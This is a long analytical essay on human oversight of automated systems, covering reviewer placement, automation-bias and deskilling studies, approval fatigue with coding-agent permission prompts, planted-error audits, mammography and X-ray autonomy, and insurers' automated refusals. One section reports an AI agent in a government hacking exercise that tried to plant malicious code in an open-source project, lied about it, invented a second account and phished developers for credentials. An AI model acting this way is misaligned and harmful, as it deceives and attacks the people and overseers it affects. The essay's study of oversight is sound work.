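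## Choosing the person's position and testing whether they can do the job

Where people have a right to a human decision, a person must be involved, regardless of cost. Where the person is there to catch errors, an organisation can have them approve decisions, monitor the system live, review decisions later or set limits in advance. The choice depends mostly on four questions. But even a well-chosen position is useless if the person can't do the job, and experiments with doctors and software testers suggest that people often can't.

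### Four questions, in order

If the organisation can undo the harm, having a person review decisions after they take effect is usually cheapest. A benefits agency, for example, can make up a small underpayment a month later. But if a family could lose its home before the review, a person has to check the decision before it takes effect.

*Can a person act in time?* If a refusal can wait a day, a caseworker can approve it before it takes effect. Delaying an emergency grant would do harm, so the software should pay it by default while someone watches and can stop a payment that looks wrong. Where nobody can intervene in time, as with emergency braking, people have to set the system's limits beforehand.

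*How many cases are there?* Suppose the agency issues 10,000 refusals a month and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take about 1,670 hours a month, or the full-time work of eleven caseworkers. An agency with three caseworkers could give each refusal less than three minutes. It would probably do better to have them properly check the 2,700 most serious or doubtful refusals, and to cover the rest with limits and a later review of a sample.

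*Can the person see evidence that the system did not supply?* A caseworker who can open the original payslip or phone the claimant can discover that the software misread something. If she sees only the software's summary, she can check whether it makes sense, but it can make sense and still be wrong. If the agency can't give her independent evidence about each case, her approval adds delay and very little protection. She would be more useful looking for unusual patterns across thousands of cases.

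| Position | Answers that point to it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The harm is hard to undo, the decision can wait, cases are few enough to check, and the person has evidence of their own | Correct decisions wait too, and work stops when staff are away |
| Live monitoring | The harm is hard to undo and waiting would do damage, but a person can still step in before it occurs | Someone has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong, and anything they miss takes effect |
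| Later review | The organisation can find the harm and repair it | The people affected live with the error until someone finds it |
| Limits set in advance | Decisions come too fast, or in too great a number, for anyone to judge each one | Someone has to foresee the danger, and a crude limit also blocks some correct decisions |

An agency may well need all four. It could require approval before it ends an award, watch emergency grants as they go out, cap the size of any cut and check small underpayments at the end of the month. No position works well if the harm is permanent, nobody can act in time and nobody can write a limit that would prevent it. In that case, the organisation should slow the process down or leave the decision unautomated.

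### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Engineers automate a plant because the machine controls it better than the operator does, then ask the operator to check that the machine is working properly and to take over when it isn't. Both tasks get harder as the automation improves, because an operator who seldom runs the plant by hand loses the skill to do so and has a poorer idea of what the plant is doing. Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument as saying that people are least prepared for the rare events in which they are most needed, and they think the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents.

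The person's position gives them only part of what they need. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which a tired or drunk overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job well. A manager can grant the power to intervene by changing a procedure. Bainbridge argues that automation itself reduces the person's knowledge and alertness, and researchers have since tested parts of this argument.

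### Pairs compared with the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, they expressed the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual results vary.

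People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A hospital that must keep a doctor in the decision would therefore usually gain by giving her the software. If the hospital could use either the doctor or the software alone, it would get better results, on average, from the stronger of the two.

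The average combines opposite effects. When people alone were better than the AI system, the pair outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the system was better, adding a person made the results worse than the system's alone, by 0.54. Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate this. In sorting photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. In nearly all the experiments, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, while people who are poor at it overrule the machine when they shouldn't.

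These results can't settle the matter for any particular workplace. The effects varied enormously between experiments, many participants were students or online workers, and average accuracy is a poor guide to rare, terrible mistakes. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if she stops a decision that would ruin the organisation. The AI systems tested also date from 2023 or earlier. Current systems are far more capable, so there are probably more decisions now where the machine does better alone and a reviewer with the last word makes things worse.

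### Doctors with a failing machine

A human reviewer may matter most when a usually reliable system fails. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in which 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its suggestions by hand to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was badly wrong.

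Half the participants saw the system's suggestion before they judged. The other half listened, gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.

In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, less often than the system they were checking. In the last block, where every suggestion was wrong, they were right 58% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, this means they caught 58% of the system's errors, while random guessing would have caught 50%. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

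In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. They could still hear a murmur, since their first answers stayed as accurate across the blocks, but they gave up correct answers when the machine disagreed. As the machine got worse, their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the machine. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the figure of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

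The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. They worked in a laboratory, with no patient to examine and no training in overseeing the system. The accuracy of real software seldom falls from 90% to zero in half an hour. The blocks always came in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect of the wrong suggestions in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. However, clinicians on a ward are busier and more tired than these volunteers, who wore headphones, and a subtler fault would be harder to notice.

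Experience made no difference in this trial, but it did in an earlier one on mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Assigning senior staff to the review would therefore help, but even the very experienced readers gave a wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

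Unlike these participants, a hospital can see thousands of results at once. A fault that no single doctor notices might show up as a sudden change in the share of patients the system classifies as abnormal. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers do this kind of monitoring, alongside reports from clinicians.

### Whether overseers lose their skills

Bainbridge's other worry was that people who stop doing a task forget how to do it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths. They looked only at colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these before the clinics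 adopted the software and in 22.4% afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reported. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for differences such as the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before the clinics adopted the software.

The clinics were not running an experiment on skill, so another change at the same time, such as in the doctors' workload, might explain part of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for a similar reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

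A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the software was statistically significant. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

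At the time of the two studies, the Polish doctors were using the software for some patients but not others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. However, their trial could easily have missed a small lasting effect, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also relied on the doctors' own estimates of polyp size, and its measure did not use the laboratory results that would show which polyps were adenomas.

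Even a temporary loss of skill would be a problem for oversight, because a doctor has to notice the software's mistakes during the months when she uses it every day, or manage without it when it crashes. The Polish study examined this situation. Her skill might recover after a year of working alone, but that would be little help in the meantime. Regular sessions without the software, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, would at least let a hospital measure whether its doctors are getting worse.

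### Agents that ask for permission

Approving a system's actions is most tedious when the system is an AI agent. A coding agent may ask for permission to run a command dozens of times in an afternoon, while the programmer is trying to do other work. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving requests but stop paying close attention. Anthropic has described the same problem in its coding agent, Claude Code.

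According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they do object to some things, though they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one. Many users have stopped answering the requests at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

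Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a study. They knew it was about coding but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate AI check that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

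The classifier let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had caught six of those. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw only a few requests, each already marked as doubtful, might do better. But these figures don't support the common assumption that adding human approval to an automatic check makes it much safer.

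Anthropic published these results to justify replacing users' approval with the classifier by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and developers may guard their own files more carefully. Anthropic also found a difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even after improvements, the classifier missed 7% of a set of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to defeat it. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people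 to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A maintainer who refused

Human review stopped a capable agent in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running agents on a hacking exercise. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source program. Outsiders can propose changes to such a program, but a change takes effect only if the program's maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer was in the loop.

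Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, came across the proposal while looking for projects to contribute to, and posted a public warning. The agent insisted that the code was harmless, then created a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to support its claim. Demir told Reuters (2026) that he began to wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). Both checks confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer agreed and refused the change.

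The conditions were much better than those Anthropic's testers faced. Demir had one proposal to examine instead of a stream of requests, and nothing happened while people argued about it. He could run the code himself instead of relying on the agent's account of it. He had no deadline and no reason to want the proposal to succeed. These are the circumstances in which the answers to the four questions favor approval. It also helped that he used an AI system as a checking tool alongside his own test.

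One refusal can't provide a catch rate, because nobody knows how many malicious changes other maintainers have accepted. This maintainer might not have spotted the code without Demir's warning. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. The agent also emailed malicious downloads to developers in an attempt to steal the login details that would let it accept its own change, so requiring a person's approval is a safeguard only if the system can't obtain those details.

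AISI's staff were supposed to control the agents, but they had no monitoring designed to watch this exercise as it ran. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On 28 July a general security system detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped everything within an hour. They could have intervened all along but didn't know they needed to. AISI has since begun to add monitoring that can block an action as it happens, along with tighter limits on what agents can reach online.

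### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most popular remedy is to have people judge before they see the machine's answer. Green cited experiments in which this improved decisions, but in the heart-sound trial it did not. The reason may be that each participant in that trial resolved conflicts between the two answers alone and often accepted the machine's. A hospital could instead keep the first answer on record and send every disagreement to a second doctor who doesn't know which answer came from the machine. Schlicker and colleagues didn't test this design, but their results suggest it is worth trying. Judging first may also help doctors keep their skills, though it takes more time for each case.

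In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing the reviewer an explanation or a confidence score, which many designers rely on, made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. They see more promise in dividing a task so that the machine does only the parts it does better than people. Only three of the experiments tried a fixed division of this kind, and the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

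Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread long or high-stakes oversight across several people. These sensible proposals draw on older research on fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues don't report any trial of them with AI agents. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, a cap on workload that kept every tester as alert as testers were early in a session might raise the catch rate after 50 requests from 5% to 17%. More than four-fifths of the dangerous commands would still get through. Capping the number of requests probably helps a competent reviewer stay competent, but it can't fix a review that fails from the start.

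Changing the interface has had mixed results. In the three-month study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight university tutors each reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the task more interesting, and tutors liked being able to share examples with one another. They remained unsure whether their work mattered because the course rarely acted on their comments, a problem that changing the interface could not fix. The study measured how the tutors felt about the work, and eight people are too few to show whether they caught more errors.

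Faas and colleagues found something similar in workshops where they gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check everything, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the system was weak and focus on the answers affected, or to focus on borderline cases.

Changing reviewers' incentives costs less than redesigning their screens. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations drop output targets for reviewers and not give the job to anyone who gains when the machine's work is approved. Demir met the second condition by accident. None of these remedies has enough evidence for an organisation to assume that it works, so each needs to be tested on the organisation's own reviewers.

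### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An agency can measure its reviewers' catch rate by slipping known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they correct. Neely (2026) recommends this test in *A human in the loop is not a control* to any executive who relies on human review, along with thresholds at which the machine must hand a case to a person.

Suppose the agency plants 100 wrong refusals over several months and its caseworkers correct 80. Their catch rate in the test is 80%, but another 100 might have given a different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result at 95% confidence:

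(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number of planted errors (100) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is roughly 71% to 87%. If caseworkers had caught 16 out of 20 errors, the same share, the range would be 58% to 92%, too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. With 320 out of 400, it would narrow to 76% to 84%. A small agency should therefore pool its results over several months before judging anyone.

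The result also gives an estimate of how many errors the reviewers miss in real work. If they catch 80% of errors and corrected 40 genuine ones last month, there were about 50 in total and they missed about ten. If their catch rate is anywhere between 71% and 87%, they could have missed roughly 6 to 16.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on which errors the agency plants. If it plants obvious typing mistakes when the real danger is a misread payslip, it will measure the wrong skill. It should copy errors that the software has actually made, include some that only the original documents reveal, and report the catch rate for each kind separately. It should plant them sparingly, since people search harder when they keep finding something. It must also ensure that a planted refusal never reaches a claimant. Anthropic's test met this last requirement by changing only the text that testers saw.

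The agency also needs to know how often caseworkers overturn correct decisions, because a person who rejects everything would catch every planted error. It can plant correct cases that look suspicious, or have an independent colleague re-examine a sample of overrides. It can then use both rates, and an estimate of how often the software is wrong, to check whether approval is still worthwhile. If the catch rate is too low, better evidence or a lighter workload may raise it. If neither does, the agency should move its caseworkers to a position where they can help, such as setting limits or watching the totals.

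### Signs of failure between tests

Planted errors take time to accumulate, so an organisation also needs warning signs in its ordinary records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several, including reviewers spending less time on each review while approvals stay constant, and no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
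|---|---|---|
| Overrides are near zero | The software makes very few errors | Plant errors and count how many reviewers catch |
| Reviews last seconds | The cases are simple | Time a careful colleague on the same cases |
| Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | The reviewers know the difficult rules well | Compare catch rates for hard and easy planted errors |
| Reviews speed up during a shift | The reviewers have settled into the work | Compare catch rates early and late in the shift |
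| Reviewers stop opening the original documents | The summary contains everything they need | Plant errors that only the documents reveal |

The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of how well a person reviews decisions. With the early benefit software described above, which was wrong in 2% of cases, a caseworker who caught 60% of errors and wrongly changed 1% of correct refusals would override about 2.2% of all refusals. With the better software, she would override about 1%, nearly all of them mistakenly. A fall in overrides from 1% to almost nothing could mean that she has stopped reading the cases, or that she has stopped overturning correct refusals.

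Managers can also ruin these measures by rewarding them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that timing reviewers and counting their decisions is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adjust their behaviour to whatever their employer counts. A caseworker with a target of three overrides a day will find three letters to change, whether or not they need changing, and one who must spend at least ten minutes on each file can leave it open without reading it.

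## Applying the criteria in medicine

Suppose a woman of 55 has a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast that can show cancer before she notices anything wrong. A person or a machine has to read the image, diagnose what it shows, choose a treatment, obtain her consent and tell her the news. In the United States, her insurer may also refuse to pay. For each task, a hospital or insurer can ask how much harm an error would do, who would answer for it, and whether the patient is owed a person's involvement.

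### Replacing the second reader

When reading a mammogram, accuracy is the main concern. A missed cancer may be much harder to treat a year later, while a false alarm means an anxious wait and perhaps a needless biopsy. Patients rarely meet the radiologist, so they would lose little human contact if software took over. Some European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, which doubles the work even though the vast majority of women do not have cancer.

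The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could reduce that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

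In a screening trial, radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel. But finding more cancers isn't always better, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before a woman's next screening round or within two years of her last one. Some were visible on the scan, and others grew later.

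The researchers aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 20%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, or about 82 women against 93. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI method met the non-inferiority criterion because the interval's upper limit is below 1.20.

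The range also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers. The cancer news site ecancer overstated the result when it reported that the method reduced later diagnoses by 12%. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

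Screening also detected a larger share of the cancers in the AI group (80.5%) than in the standard group (73.8%). In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

The trial supports removing the second reader from most scans, but it did not test removing the last one, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. Two Norwegian trials, which aim to include about 140,000 and 40,000 women, do not test that either. Radiologists in the first judge each scan before they see the AI result, while those in the second see it from the start, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*. A British trial with 700,000 women is testing software as a replacement for the second reader, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. The Australian state of New South Wales has replaced the second reader with software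 for women having their first screening mammogram, after a staged rollout in which 20% fewer women were called back (Rough, 2026, *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*).

### Scans that no person reads

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to testing the removal of the last human reader. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two methods to the same 31,301 women. In the AI method, software scored each scan from 1 to 10, and the 19,917 scans that scored 7 or less were declared normal without a human reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan without AI, so no woman depended on the software alone.

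The AI method needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 228 cancers, compared with 198. It would also have recalled about 220 more women for further tests, raising the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. This relative increase of 14.8% was well outside the trial's 5% margin for non-inferiority.

Radiologists found all 228 cancers in scans they read with AI support, so leaving the other scans unread did not contribute to the extra detections. Standard reading found 11 cancers among the scans the software cleared, nine of them on tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional mammogram. It also found 13 cancers that two radiologists with AI support had missed. A programme that used AI support for the riskier scans and had one radiologist read the low-risk ones might keep most of the gain and find some of the 11.

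That radiologist would have to read about 1,800 low-risk scans for each cancer found, even if she caught all 11. If each reading cost $10, that would be about $18,000 per cancer, plus the cost of recalling healthy women. A health service might well consider that worth paying. But where radiologists are scarce, she could instead be reading scans of patients with symptoms. She might also catch fewer than 11 if she knew the software had already judged the scans low-risk.

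The trial can't show how many interval cancers would follow if a programme relied on the software, because every woman's scans were also read in the standard way. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues asked for more research on the legal and safety questions raised by leaving scans unread.

Other studies have similar results and similar limits. In a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, letting software decide which scans people read would have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). In 2023, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on a Stockholm study of 55,581 women in which AI as the only reader led to the detection of 246 cancers, compared with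 250 for two radiologists. But radiologists still discussed each suspicious scan and decided whom to recall, so the software acted alone only when it cleared a woman.

A programme also cannot assume that software will perform as well in its own clinics as it did in a trial. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. Of all cancers, including those that appeared later, the system detected 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to reset its threshold for flagging a scan as suspicious because the new scans differed too much from the old ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of work published up to 2025,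 concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. The Córdoba trial, published in 2026, weakens that conclusion only a little, because a human read every participant's scans.

### Devices authorised to decide alone

Regulators have authorised some systems to give a result that no clinician has checked. The first was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018. It examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It decides only whether to refer the patient to a specialist, who makes the diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that in a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic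 Complications From Retinal Findings* (2026) reports higher detection rates for two later systems, about 96% for EyeArt and 92% to 93% for AEYE-DS, which works with a handheld camera.

LumineticsCore works alone, and its error rate should be judged against the care patients would otherwise receive, which may be none. Among 1,000 patients with diabetes, 200 of whom have the eye disease, it would miss about 26 cases and needlessly refer about 74 patients. But many people with diabetes never have an eye examination, because specialists are scarce, family doctors don't refer them or they don't go. If only half of these 1,000 patients saw a specialist who made no mistakes, the specialist would find about 100 cases. The device could find 174 if all 1,000 were tested at their family doctor's office.

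Digital Diagnostics, the maker of LumineticsCore, accepts liability by contract, so the clinician who uses it is not liable. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. The arrangement shows that someone can be held liable for a machine's error without a doctor approving each result. Digital Diagnostics' own page, *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, describes an American Medical Association (AMA) policy that gives autonomous systems the responsibility for managing liability. When software only advises, most legal experts hold the clinician responsible, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026). As the software improves, doctors may face claims for ignoring good advice as well as for following bad advice.

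ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, automatically reports chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and removes them from the radiologist's list. It is certified for use in the European Union, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit*. In a Finnish study of 9,579 past X-rays, Oxipit says, it left 99.8% of the abnormal ones for a radiologist and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones. At those rates, it would have cleared about 1,700 X-rays, or 18% of the total, and about ten of those would have been abnormal. Requiring high confidence limits such errors but leaves most normal X-rays for radiologists to read.

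There is little evidence from everyday use. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays and found only one large study under real conditions. In that study, an earlier one of Vasilev's own in Moscow, software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays and missed 290 abnormal ones, or about one in every 1,090 it cleared.

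The review gives the Moscow software a sensitivity of 99.9% and no false positives. These figures are correct only if every X-ray the software left for radiologists was abnormal, which would make 45% of a general screening population abnormal. The review puts the usual share at 1% to 20%. With 290 misses, the sensitivity would be about 99% if 5% of the X-rays were truly abnormal, and about 95% if 1% were. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use, but one study that leaves the software's accuracy this uncertain is weak support for that.

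The United Kingdom does not allow this use, because its radiation rules require a human operator to sign the report on every X-ray (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). Those rules don't cover photographs of the eye. In Scotland's diabetic eye screening, software has replaced the first human grader, and only images with suspected disease go to a person (*Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy*, 2022). A Scottish patient can receive an all-clear from software for her eyes but not for her lungs because the rules depend on the type of equipment rather than the harm an error would do.

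Nash and colleagues, most of whom work in British hospitals, want the rules to change, with safeguards. They report that about 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report, so requiring a radiologist to read every image also harms patients. They recommend that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that software clears, both to check its performance and to stay familiar with normal X-rays. Trainees could learn from the same sample.

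### Diagnosis, treatment, consent and bad news

A patient with a normal X-ray can still be ill. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a more detailed scan whatever the X-ray shows. Diagnosis combines the image with the patient's history, an examination and often a biopsy. A mistake can lead to needless surgery or months without treatment. There is usually time to check, and few patients reach this stage. In an early analysis of MASAI, radiologists recalled only about 2% of women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. It is therefore practical to require a clinician's approval, and she can examine the patient to collect evidence that the software lacks. But as software gets better at complex cases, hospitals will have to test whether she still improves the diagnosis.

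Choosing a treatment involves both a prediction and a preference. For many early breast cancers, trials with 20 years of follow-up found that women survived equally well whether surgeons removed the whole breast or removed only the tumour and followed with radiotherapy. Software might estimate a woman's risks under each option better than her surgeon, but it can't decide for her whether she would rather keep her breast or avoid weeks of radiotherapy, so the patient must stay involved in the decision. Software could replace the doctor's part in the prediction, and Utah is already testing software that renews some prescriptions without a doctor.

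The patient's consent is necessary for a different reason from the surgeon's skill. If a surgeon operates on a competent adult who has refused, she wrongs him even if the operation saves his life, and greater accuracy would not change that. Software may be able to explain the options, however. In 2023 Hannah Decker and colleagues found that a chatbot's descriptions of six common operations were easier to read than consent forms written by surgeons, and reviewers rated them more complete. But a form is only part of the process, because a frightened patient may not know what to ask. Somebody has to check that the patient has understood, and software might eventually do this well too.

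Even telling a patient about a test result doesn't always require a person. Bryan Steitz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 8,139 people who had looked up test results online at four American medical centres. About 96% wanted to see their results immediately, even before a clinician had contacted them, and the share was almost as high among those with abnormal results. Patients who hadn't chosen to look online may feel differently. But a hospital that makes everyone wait for a call may be following its own idea of kindness rather than its patients' wishes. Software can deliver a routine all-clear. A patient who has cancer may want the facts at once and still deserve to have someone sit with her afterwards, as the family of the dying man in Fremont expected.

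### Insurers' refusals

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna would cover the test or procedure. If it was not, a doctor could sign the refusal as part of a batch without opening any patient's file.

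At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 150 doctors for two months. Cigna replied that the program sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, did not use AI, and was used only after patients had received care. That timing limits the harm, since nobody went without a test. But one patient, himself a doctor, was billed about $350 for a vitamin D test and had to appeal all the way to an outside reviewer, who decided that he had needed the test.

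Cigna needed the signatures because state rules already called for a doctor to make refusals on medical grounds. The doctors were in the loop only as what Crootof and colleagues call stand-ins, because they could not have caught an error that only the patient's file would reveal.

Several states have since passed laws about automated refusals:

- *California*, since January 2025, has barred software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must decide, taking account of the patient's own history.
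- *Texas*, since September 2025, has barred the companies that review claims from using an automated system to make a refusal, in whole or in part.
- *Maryland*, since October 2025, has had similar limits to California's, and insurers must report whether they used AI in their refusals.
- *Arizona*, since July 2026, has required a doctor to review each medical refusal individually, use independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

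These laws still let insurers approve claims automatically, which is sensible because a wrong approval costs an insurer some money, while a wrong refusal may leave a patient without treatment. The insurer also profits from refusing, so software that served the insurer's interests perfectly might still treat patients unfairly.

It is not yet clear whether the laws have made refusals fairer or less common. They have been in force for less than two years, and federal law largely exempts health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Requiring a doctor to decide would not by itself have stopped Cigna's doctors, who did formally decide. Arizona's wording addresses the problem more directly, but a regulator who sees only a signature can't tell whether the doctor used any judgement. Successful appeals are also a poor guide, because few people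 appeal. In 2023 people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims, according to KFF, a health policy organisation. Regulators would learn more by timing the reviews and having independent doctors decide a sample of the refused claims again.

The reviewer's incentives also matter. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began a pilot in six states in which private companies use AI to check requests for certain treatments. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save. Their clinicians may therefore be under pressure to refuse, even if they read every file carefully.

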